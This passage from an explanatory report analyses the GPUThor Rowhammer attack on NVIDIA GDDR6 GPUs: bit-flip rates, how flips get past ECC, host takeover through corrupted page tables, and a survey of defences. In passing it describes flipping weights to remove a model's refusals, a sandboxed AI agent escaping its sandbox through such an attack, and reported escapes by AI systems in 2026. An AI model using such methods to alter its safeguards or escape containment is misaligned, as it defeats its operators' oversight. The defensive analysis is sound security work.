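*GPUThor* passed that point by hammering unevenly. Earlier attacks opened the aggressor rows and the decoys about equally often, but *GPUThor* opens the aggressor row much more often than any decoy. Earlier attacks could not do this on GPUs because the hardware merges repeated requests for the same row into one, and because researchers did not know when TRR, the memory's built-in defence, took action. *GPUThor* keeps the requests separate and shows that TRR acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

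TRR still limits the attack. When the aggressor row received more than about a third of all row openings, the test flip no longer appeared reliably. The team suspects that above this level the chip always refreshes the victim row.

The strongest attack on DDR4 produces about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. With ECC off, the A5000 had about two-thirds as many. The next table compares the number of double flips the formula predicts with the team's count, scaled up to a full gigabyte.

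| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Predicted double flips per gigabyte | Counted double flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 39 | 52 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 42 | 60 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 98 | 106 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 | 1,224 |

The counts are a little higher than predicted on every card, so weak cells may cluster slightly, but chance explains most of the double flips. The attack produced enough single flips that some landed in the same block, so it didn't need a special method for pairing them.

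The team tested a quarter or half of a gigabyte per card and found 387 double flips in all, 306 of them on the A5000, which also had two triple flips. The paper counted these flips with ECC off, as The Hacker News correctly reports, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes them as errors recorded with ECC on. They are flips that a SECDED code would have failed to repair, but they don't show how a card behaved with ECC on.

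### What happened with ECC on

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, the only one of the four cards they owned. In August, The Hacker News reported that hammering one bank of the A6000 for a day had produced 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The September version of the paper reports 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from four banks. The August figures appear to come from an earlier stage of the same work, which would also explain why the press reported one crash every two hours and the paper reports one an hour.

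The 94 errors are more than the 53 double flips the team had counted in four A6000 banks with ECC off. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Each campaign lasted at least a day per bank, but the one with ECC on may have given each row more chances to flip.

Uncorrectable errors were less safe than the small code suggests. The A6000 tried to repair blocks even when it had detected two flips, and each attempt could damage other bits. After an uncorrectable error, 2 to 13 of the bits in the 32 bytes were wrong, about five on average. Programs already running on the GPU could also keep using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

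This delay probably matters little for an AI model. The host computer can't send the GPU new commands during those 10 milliseconds, so the program serving the model would have little chance to collect a wrong answer before the driver stopped it. The delay is much more useful to an attacker whose own program is already running on the GPU and waiting for the error.

The silent corruption began with three flips in one block. The GPU treated them as a correctable error and flipped a fourth bit, just as the small code does when positions 1, 2 and 4 flip. The program kept running with all four bits wrong. The GPU counted the error as corrected, although The Next Web writes that such an error leaves no trace. The owner would see one more successful repair in the log, which is arguably more misleading than no entry.

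If a 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights and errors are equally likely at every bit position, four wrong bits have about a 23% chance of including a top exponent bit. Otherwise, the model would probably work much as before. An attacker who only wanted to make a model useless could therefore succeed with a few silent errors, but would first have to find where they occur.

These places are rare. The same random-chance calculation predicts about 0.03 triple flips in the four A6000 banks and about three on the whole card. The team found one in those four banks, so it was either lucky or had found a cluster of weak cells. At one day per bank, searching all 384 banks would take more than a year, but an attacker could stop at the first success and might be able to hammer several banks at once.

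### Root access on one card

The team also used the errors to corrupt page tables and take over the host computer with ECC on. The paper shows this only on the A6000, although The Next Web writes that it worked on all four types of card. On the other three, the team showed a takeover with ECC off, which took about a minute from start to finish.

Of the 95 errors on the A6000, 27 changed a page-table entry in a useful way. One was the silent corruption and the other 26 were uncorrectable errors. The two kinds led to different results:

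| | Silent corruption | Uncorrectable error |
|---|---|---|
| Usable errors found | 1 | 26 |
| Time before the driver stops the attacker's program | No limit | About 10 milliseconds |
| Root access with the IOMMU on | Yes | Not shown |
| Root access with the IOMMU off | Follows from the result with it on | Yes |

If an error is uncorrectable, the attacker has to finish before the driver detects it. The steps that gave the team root access took less than a millisecond, and the access survived the crash that followed. The team assumed the attacker already knew where the operating system keeps a particular piece of data, an assumption also made in earlier attacks on the host.

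ECC increased the total time on the A6000 from about one minute to about four days. The team spent nearly all of that time finding suitable groups of weak cells without setting off uncorrectable errors, because each such error makes the GPU retire the affected row. After that, gaining access to GPU memory took less than two minutes. Four days is enough to discourage some attackers, but not one who rents the same card for a week or has stolen the account of someone who uses it regularly.

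The evidence about the A100, a data-centre card, is much weaker. The Next Web repeats a report by BleepingComputer, a technology news site, that the takeover could still work on A100s. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which protects other users from a crash. But its ECC is also SECDED, so the paper argues that a triple flip could still cause silent corruption. The team reports no flips of any kind on an A100, and NVIDIA has said that the same hammering patterns produced none on cards with HBM2e, the memory used in most A100s. The argument therefore shows only that ECC alone would not protect an A100 if someone found a way to cause triple flips there.

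The paper's list of tested cards includes none with GDDR7, so GDDR7's resistance to this attack remains untested, although The Next Web writes that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7 cards. *GPUThor* predicts that GDDR7's on-die ECC will remain vulnerable to multiple flips in the same block.

### New advice and an unrepeated result

The team reported the attack to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 29 April 2026 and kept it private until late August. NVIDIA then issued a new notice, on 21 August according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among American researchers, summarised the notice for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends system-level ECC, but now together with IOMMU isolation and monitoring for errors and unexpected resets. It also recommends data-centre products for users who need more assurance. OSG warns that ECC is not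 a complete defence and that a driver update alone won't solve the problem.

In a little over a year, ECC went from the main answer to one of several measures. According to OSG, NVIDIA now says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host. With the IOMMU on, the team showed no takeover from any of the 26 usable uncorrectable errors, but they did gain root access with the silent corruption. "Substantially limit" is accurate, but "block" is too strong for silent corruption.

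No other group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. The team plans to release its code on 15 November, the first day of the conference where it will present the paper. Until then, other researchers would have to rebuild the hammering method from the paper's description, and they would need a card that lets them turn ECC on.

All the results with ECC on come from a single A6000, so replication matters more here than for the earlier attacks. Hu and colleagues found a 17-fold range in flip rates among A6000s. Double flips grow with the square of the flip rate, so that range would mean a nearly 300-fold difference in double flips. A card with a tenth as many flips as the team's would have about one uncorrectable error every four days instead of one an hour, and practically no triple flips. A more vulnerable card would have many more of both. The A5000 had three times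 as many flips per gigabyte, and the team estimates that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

Kaspersky's September 2026 article on *GPUThor* calls the attack "partially effective". That is a reasonable judgment of how easily someone could use it today, but it understates the result for A6000 owners, who had relied on ECC as a complete defence and now know that it failed on at least one card.

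### What ECC still prevents

ECC still repairs nearly all the flips that *GPUThor* causes. With ECC off, about 99.8% of the flips counted on the A6000 and about 99.3% on the A5000 were alone in their 16-byte block. With ECC on, none of those flips would have affected a stored weight. Nearly all the remaining errors were ones that ECC detected but could not correct, which crash the program. On the A6000, there were 94 of these for each silent corruption, although that ratio is very uncertain because it is based on one silent event.

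ECC also makes it much harder to change a model's behaviour by hammering its weights. Coalson and colleagues removed a model's refusals with 19 to 25 changes. With ECC on, each change would need at least three flips in the same block, and the attempted repair would flip another bit that the attacker had not chosen. On a card with about three blocks where that many flips can be produced, the attacker has almost no choice of which weights to damage and would find it easier to corrupt a page table.

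ECC can make matters worse, however, when an attacker only wants to interrupt a service. A random double flip usually has no noticeable effect on a model with ECC off, but with ECC on it stops every program on the card, because the A6000 can't confine the error to one of them. The card then stays unusable until someone resets it. Cui and colleagues' figures for Delta suggest a recovery time of about 18 minutes. *GPUThor* calculates that one crash an hour would keep a card out of service 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. At the crash rate estimated for the A5000, the calculated downtime is nearly half the day.

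The GPU can then run out of spare memory rows. After each uncorrectable error, it replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that marks the card as defective and qualifies it for replacement under warranty. The team triggered this flag on the A6000 within 18 hours and notes that a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card for free.

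Once a bank has no spare rows left, its weak rows stay in use, and the same error can return after every reset. An attacker who had found such a row would no longer have to search for an hour between crashes. ECC would still keep the card's data correct almost all the time, but the attacker could shut the card down at will until the owner replaced it or stopped sharing it.

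## Other protections: memory design, tenant isolation and checks on the model

ECC deals with bits that have already flipped, but memory can also be designed so that an attacker can't open a row often enough to flip bits. Operators can keep untrusted programs off the GPU or check the model's weights for changes. Current GPUs have only some of these protections, and none gives complete protection.

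### Counting row openings

TRR, the defence in current GDDR6 chips, does its work during ordinary refresh commands. *GPUThor* estimates that TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals on the cards where its attack succeeded. A bank on an A6000 has time for about 27 row openings per interval, so it can go through more than 1,900 before TRR protects any victim row.

Refresh management (RFM) links protection to the number of row openings instead. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a counter that tracks these openings in each bank. At a first threshold, the memory controller can send an RFM command, which gives the chip extra time to refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows. The controller may delay the command to keep data flowing, but at a higher threshold the bank stops accepting requests until a refresh lowers the count. Faster hammering therefore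 triggers more protective refreshes. The chip still has to identify the right rows, and decoys might mislead a poor tracker.

Accounts differ on whether GPUs already have RFM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that GDDR6 and GDDR6X were the first GDDR memories to use it, and they measured delays typical of RFM on the RTX 4060, RTX 3080 and RTX 3070 Ti. *GPUThor* lists RFM among the defences that GPU memory should adopt. Both could be right if the standard defines the feature but some cards don't use it. *GPUThor* found no flips on Ada workstation cards, the same generation as the RTX 4060. RFM might be the reason, but no one has tested this by turning it off and hammering again.

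Newer data-centre memory also supports RFM. Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* lists RFM and an adaptive version of it. According to the 2025 announcement on Business Wire, HBM4 adds directed refresh management, which lets the controller specify which row to protect. The H100 uses HBM3, but support in the standard doesn't prove that the H100's memory controller sends RFM commands.

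RFM also creates new problems, because other programs have to wait while a bank refreshes or stops accepting requests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these waits to slow other programs on a shared GPU by an average factor of 4.8, though for a model's owner, slower service is still better than silently corrupted weights. The delays also leak information, and by timing their own reads, the researchers could often tell which application another user was running. In *RogueRFM*, Taneja and Qureshi (2025) used similar delays to pass up to 31.3 kilobytes a second between programs, even when the programs used separate banks.

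Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is more precise because every row has its own counter. When a row has been opened too often, the memory alerts the system, which pauses traffic while the chip protects the neighbouring rows, according to Circuits Assembly. Opening decoy rows doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't hide the counts of other rows. The weakest cell in the first A6000 study needed about 12,300 openings to flip, so an alert at 4,000 would stop the attack well before that.

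A two-byte counter for each two-kilobyte row would take up only 0.1% of the memory. The bigger drawback is delay, because the chip has to update a counter whenever it opens a row. In 2024 JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added this kind of counting, called PRAC, to DDR5, the main memory of ordinary computers. For GPUs, *GPUThor* describes the overheads of PRAC and similar designs as unexplored.

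Other additions in GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, include on-die ECC and error scrubbing, which searches memory for errors and repairs them, according to Design And Reuse's *JEDEC Publishes GDDR7 Graphics Memory Standard*. Both deal with bit flips that have already happened.

### Codes that repair more than one flip

A stronger error-correcting code could repair the double flips that now crash an A6000. The card appears to store 16 check bits for every 32 bytes of data. With 19, a standard code (extended BCH) could correct any two flips in those 32 bytes and detect any three. The extra storage would rise from 6.25% to 7.4% of the data, or to 9.4% if the card stored check bits in whole bytes.

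The benefit can be estimated from the flip rates in *GPUThor*, assuming that flips fall at random:

| | A6000 | A5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per card with three flips, which would cause a crash | About 11 | About 190 |
| Blocks per card with four flips, which might corrupt data silently | About 0.01 | About 0.5 |

With its present code, the A6000 would have roughly 5,000 places where a double flip causes a crash and about three where a triple flip might pass silently. The stronger code would therefore help greatly on this card, but less on the A5000. A better hammering method could reduce the gain, because the number of blocks with four flips grows with the fourth power of the flip rate.

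*GPUThor* suggests Chipkill, a type of ECC used in servers that spreads each block of data over several memory chips so that it can survive the failure of a whole one. That would be awkward with GDDR6, where every chip has its own connection to the GPU, and *GPUThor* warns that it would take extra storage and slow the memory. HBM3 already has some ability to repair multiple errors. According to Synopsys, it reports with each read whether it corrected one error, corrected several or left some uncorrected.

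Researchers have also proposed cryptographic check values for page tables. An attacker who flipped several bits would then need to produce a matching check value without knowing the secret key. These values would protect against takeovers but not against flipped weights, unless the GPU stored them for all its memory.

### Replacing damaged memory

GPUs can stop using faulty memory by replacing a damaged row with a spare (row remapping) or by no longer giving the affected page to programs (page retirement).

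These repairs work well for accidental faults because a few defective cells cause most of the errors, so replacing a few rows can fix a card. Rowhammer affects cells that work normally until someone hammers the rows beside them, and there are far too many of these cells to replace. The A6000 allows at most 512 remappings across the whole card, about a tenth of the number of places where *GPUThor*'s results imply a double flip.

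An attacker can also exploit the repair system. Once a bank has no spare rows left, they can study an error that returns after every reset and plan a page-table attack around it. Alternatively, they can avoid triggering remapping by not causing uncorrectable errors during the search. Silent corruption doesn't trigger remapping either.

Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated remapping failures. *GPUThor* predicts that this will slow attacks that use uncorrectable errors but not prevent them.

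The driver could instead retire a row as soon as ECC corrects a single flip in it, before a second flip occurs. *GPUThor* notes that similar software defences for ordinary computers might work on GPUs. But if weak cells are randomly placed, about a fifth of the rows on the tested A6000 would contain at least one. An attacker who kept hammering could therefore force the driver to retire nearly ten of the card's 48 gigabytes.

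### Keeping users apart

If only one customer uses a GPU, no other customer can hammer the rows next to that customer's weights. *GPUThor* advises against sharing cards between tenants, according to The Hacker News. NVIDIA's August 2026 notice is less strict and, according to OSG, asks operators to review their sharing and isolation controls. OSG told its sites to start with shared machines, GDDR6 cards and systems where users can run any GPU program they like.

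Giving each customer a separate GPU can be expensive. Three customers who each keep a GPU busy for 30% of the day could share one card, but they would need three if separated. The Next Web points out that separation conflicts with the business of companies that rent out shared GPU time by the hour.

Multi-Instance GPU gives each user a fixed slice of the card with its own memory channels. The tradeoff is that a model that needs more memory than its slice has can't use spare memory from another slice.

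The case for this protection is based on its design. Researchers have not flipped bits in the HBM of a working GPU, so they have had no way to test whether hammering in one slice can corrupt another. Users could still hammer memory within their own slice. No one has tested whether that could corrupt their page tables, or whether a corrupted entry could then point outside the slice.

Confidential computing protects against co-tenants in the same way as any unshared card, but its effect on page-table attacks is unknown.

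### Untrusted programs on an unshared card

The Next Web argues that a GPU not shared with other customers is still exposed if it runs untrusted code, and that most GPUs used for AI do. Its examples are a model downloaded from the internet, a software package used by a training script, and an AI agent working in a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain it).

The objection is sound, but a bit flip would not help the attacker equally in all three cases. A malicious package in a training script runs with the script's own permissions, so it can change the weights directly. A downloaded model can hammer memory only if it comes with program code, because a file of weights alone doesn't control the order in which the GPU opens memory rows.

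The sandboxed agent is the most serious case, because the operator relies on the sandbox to contain it and a page-table attack could bypass that barrier. The attack is possible only if the agent can run its own programs on the GPU. According to the article, two escapes by AI systems in the summer of 2026 did not need a hardware flaw.

An attacker can even benefit from having the card to themselves. The *GPUThor* takeover with ECC enabled assumed a single tenant, because memory allocation is then more predictable. Operators who stop sharing cards therefore still need to control who can start GPU programs and to protect the host.

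### Limiting access to the host

The IOMMU stops an attacker who controls GPU memory from directly overwriting the host's memory, but it does not protect the model's weights. Lin and colleagues bypassed it by exploiting mistakes in NVIDIA's driver, and *GPUThor* later used the same method. Updating the driver can fix known mistakes of this kind, so operators need both the IOMMU and an up-to-date driver.

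This protection is off on many machines. *GPUThor* notes that the IOMMU is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. OSG tells administrators to verify that it is enabled and enforcing isolation. The second check matters because an IOMMU in pass-through mode is on but gives devices access to all of the host's memory.

### Making memory harder to predict

Attackers can reuse their map of a card's weak cells because large blocks of memory keep the same physical layout. If the driver chose a new layout each time a program started, attackers would have to find the weak cells again. The memory manager could also delay reusing freed memory or reallocate it in random order, which would make it harder for attackers to get a model's data placed on a weak cell.

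These changes need no new hardware, but they may waste some memory and slow down address lookups. For GPUs, they are still only proposals.

A random memory layout now protects cards without ECC less than it did, because better hammering lets *GPUThor* repeat its search in about a minute at most. With ECC on, the search takes about four days, so having to repeat it would seriously hinder an attacker.

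Random memory allocation would also make the takeover itself harder with ECC on. After an uncorrectable error, programs can't allocate more GPU memory, so the attacker has to place a page table in advance at the exact spot where the corrupted entry will point. *GPUThor* could predict this spot because the driver allocates memory in a regular order.

### Watching error counters

In its notice, NVIDIA tells operators to watch error counts, resets and row remappings. These are most useful while an attacker is searching for weak memory cells. With ECC on, the search takes days and works by causing corrected errors, whereas the final attack takes less than two minutes.

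A burst of corrected errors on a card that has never had any is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of an attack. The *GPUThor* researchers advise operators to treat a spike "as an attack in progress", according to The Next Web. Following that advice would cause false alarms, since the supercomputer Delta logged more than 112,000 corrected errors in one day with no known attacker. After a burst, the operator could move the model to another card and check which programs had been running.

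Hiding the error counter from ordinary users wouldn't stop the search, because an attacker can also detect a correction from how long a program takes to finish. Monitoring the counter can miss an attack, because it becomes unreliable during heavy hammering and shows nothing on a card with ECC off.

### Hashing the weights in memory

The weights of a deployed model don't change, so any difference from the original indicates damage or tampering. The operator can divide the weights into blocks, compute a hash of each block when the model loads, and recompute the hashes at intervals. A good hash will detect even one flipped bit, so it will also detect a change that removes refusals but barely affects ordinary test scores.

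This check can be quick. An A6000 can read 768 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds to read a 16-gigabyte model. That is about as long as the model takes to produce one token, which also requires reading every weight. One check a minute would use about 0.04% of the card's time, although a cryptographic hash would take longer than a simple checksum. Storing one 32-byte hash per megabyte would let the operator reload just the damaged block, and the hashes would take up only half a megabyte in total.

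A damaged model keeps answering until the next check. If checks run once a minute, the operator would discover the damage after 30 seconds on average.

A simple checksum detects most accidental bit flips, but an attacker might choose two flips that cancel out in the checksum, which a cryptographic hash prevents. An attacker who can only use Rowhammer would struggle to undo a flip before the next check, because a weak cell usually flips in only one direction.

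An attacker who can write to all of GPU memory is much harder to catch. They could restore the weights just before a check, or change the checking program. Checking at random times makes the first harder. The operator can prevent the second by copying the weights to another machine and hashing them there, but this is slower. Hashing only the weights also doesn't detect the altered matrix library in GPUBreach, so the operator would need to hash program code too.

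Another proposal reduces the checking needed by adding "honeypot" neurons, decoys meant to attract an attacker searching for damaging bits to flip. The owner then checks mainly these neurons' weights. But an attacker who knows which neurons are decoys can avoid them, and random flips will nearly always land in other weights.

During training, the weights change at every step, so operators have no fixed hash to check them against. They can compare replicas instead, as the Laguna engineers do.

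### Checksummed matrix multiplication

Hashes can't detect an arithmetic circuit that reads correct weights and multiplies them incorrectly. Checksummed multiplication can. Suppose a layer multiplies a row of inputs *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get a row of outputs *y*. Before the model goes into use, the operator adds up each row of *W* and stores the totals as *s*. A correct multiplication then satisfies:

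sum of the outputs = *x* · *s*

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, and the weights are 1 and 4 in the first row and 2 and 5 in the second. The outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which add up to 31. The stored row totals are 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If a memory fault turns the weight 4 into 8, the second output becomes 31 and the outputs add up to 39, so the check fails with a difference of 8.

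A second checksum can locate the error. If the second column counts double, the stored totals are 9 and 12, and the correct result is 2 × 9 + 3 × 12 = 54. The damaged outputs give 8 + 2 × 31 = 70, which is 16 too high. This is twice the error of 8 in the first checksum, so the error is in the second column. Subtracting 8 from 31 gives the correct output, 23.

The stored totals must be calculated from undamaged weights. If the program recalculates them after a flip, they will include the wrong weight and the check will pass.

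For a matrix with 4,096 columns, one checksum adds about 0.02% more multiplications. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to add up the outputs, and its multiplication programs are tuned for particular matrix sizes.

Rounding limits the precision of the check. With 4,096 FP16 outputs around 1, random rounding errors would typically add up to about 0.02, so the operator has to allow a small mismatch. A flip in a low mantissa bit may go unnoticed, but it would rarely matter. A flip that changes a weight from 0.005 to 1.28 would stand out if the input it multiplies were around 1. BF16 rounds about eight times more coarsely than FP16, so small errors are easier to miss.

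An attacker with write access could change two weights in the same row by opposite amounts, which would leave the first checksum unchanged. They could also alter the stored totals. The check covers only matrix multiplication, so faults in steps such as normalisation need other tests.

### Limiting the damage

Some measures make a model less sensitive to errors without detecting them. Capping the values that pass between layers takes little computation and works well against exponent errors that make values enormous, as Hong and colleagues found with AlexNet. Language models need a higher cap because some of their normal values are very large. An attacker can also choose bit flips that keep values below the cap, as many flips in the second-highest exponent bit do.

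Quantising the weights to INT8 limits the damage from each bit flip and saves memory. It makes attacks harder but not impossible, since Xu and colleagues ruined an INT8 model's mathematics score in simulation.

### Running the model twice and reloading it

Repeating a request on a second GPU and comparing the outputs can reveal flipped bits in the weights, altered code and arithmetic faults. The two GPUs need separate copies of the model and exactly repeatable calculations. Checking every request doubles the computation, while checking one in a hundred adds about 1%.

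A small sample is enough to find frequent errors. If a fault changes a share *p* of the answers, the chance of seeing it in *n* checked requests is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In 100 checks, a fault that changes 10% of answers has a better than 99.9% chance of appearing, but one that changes a single answer in 10,000 has only a 1% chance. The checks would therefore probably miss a backdoor that responds to a rare trigger, although a hash of the weights would reveal it. To limit the extra computation during training, Altenbernd and Wiesner repeated a step only when its update looked suspicious.

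Regularly reloading the weights removes flips, even undetected ones. If a clean copy is in the host's main memory, a PCIe 4.0 connection (up to 32 gigabytes a second) can transfer 16 gigabytes in about half a second. But each reload could give an attacker another chance to steer the weights onto a weak memory cell. Overwriting the weights in place avoids this because it doesn't free their memory, although if a weight is already on a weak cell, the attacker can hammer that cell again.

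### What each measure covers

"Partly" in this table means that the measure helps in some cases or makes an attack harder.

| Measure | Accidental flips | Co-tenant flips in weights | Page-table attacks | Arithmetic faults | Available on GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level ECC | Repairs most | Repairs most | Partly | No | Yes |
| RFM | Only flips from heavy row use | Partly | Partly | No | Signs of it on some GeForce cards |
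| PRAC | Only flips from heavy row use | Should prevent | Should prevent | No | In the DDR5 standard, not shown on GPUs |
| Stronger multi-bit ECC | Repairs more | Repairs more | Partly | No | Partly, in HBM3 |
| Row remapping and page retirement | Yes, for lasting faults | Little | Little | No | Yes |
| One tenant per GPU | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Multi-Instance GPU | No | Yes, by design | Untested | No | Mainly data-centre cards |
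| Confidential computing | No | Yes, by design | Unknown | No | Some data-centre cards |
| IOMMU | No | No | Protects the host only, and partly | No | Yes, in the host |
| Less predictable allocation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Proposed |
| Error monitoring | Detects those ECC notices | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, with ECC on |
| Hashes of weights | Detects those in weights | Detects | Detects changed weights, unless the attacker interferes | No | Possible in software |
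| Checksummed multiplication | Detects large errors in weights | Detects large errors | Partly | Detects those in matrix multiplication | Possible in software |
| Limits on activations | Reduces harm | Partly | No | Reduces harm | Possible in software |
| INT8 weights | Reduces harm | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Redundant runs | Detects changed answers | Detects changed answers | Partly | Detects changed answers | Possible in software |
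| Regular reloading | Removes those in weights | Until the next attack | Repairs weights but leaves the attacker's access | No | Yes |
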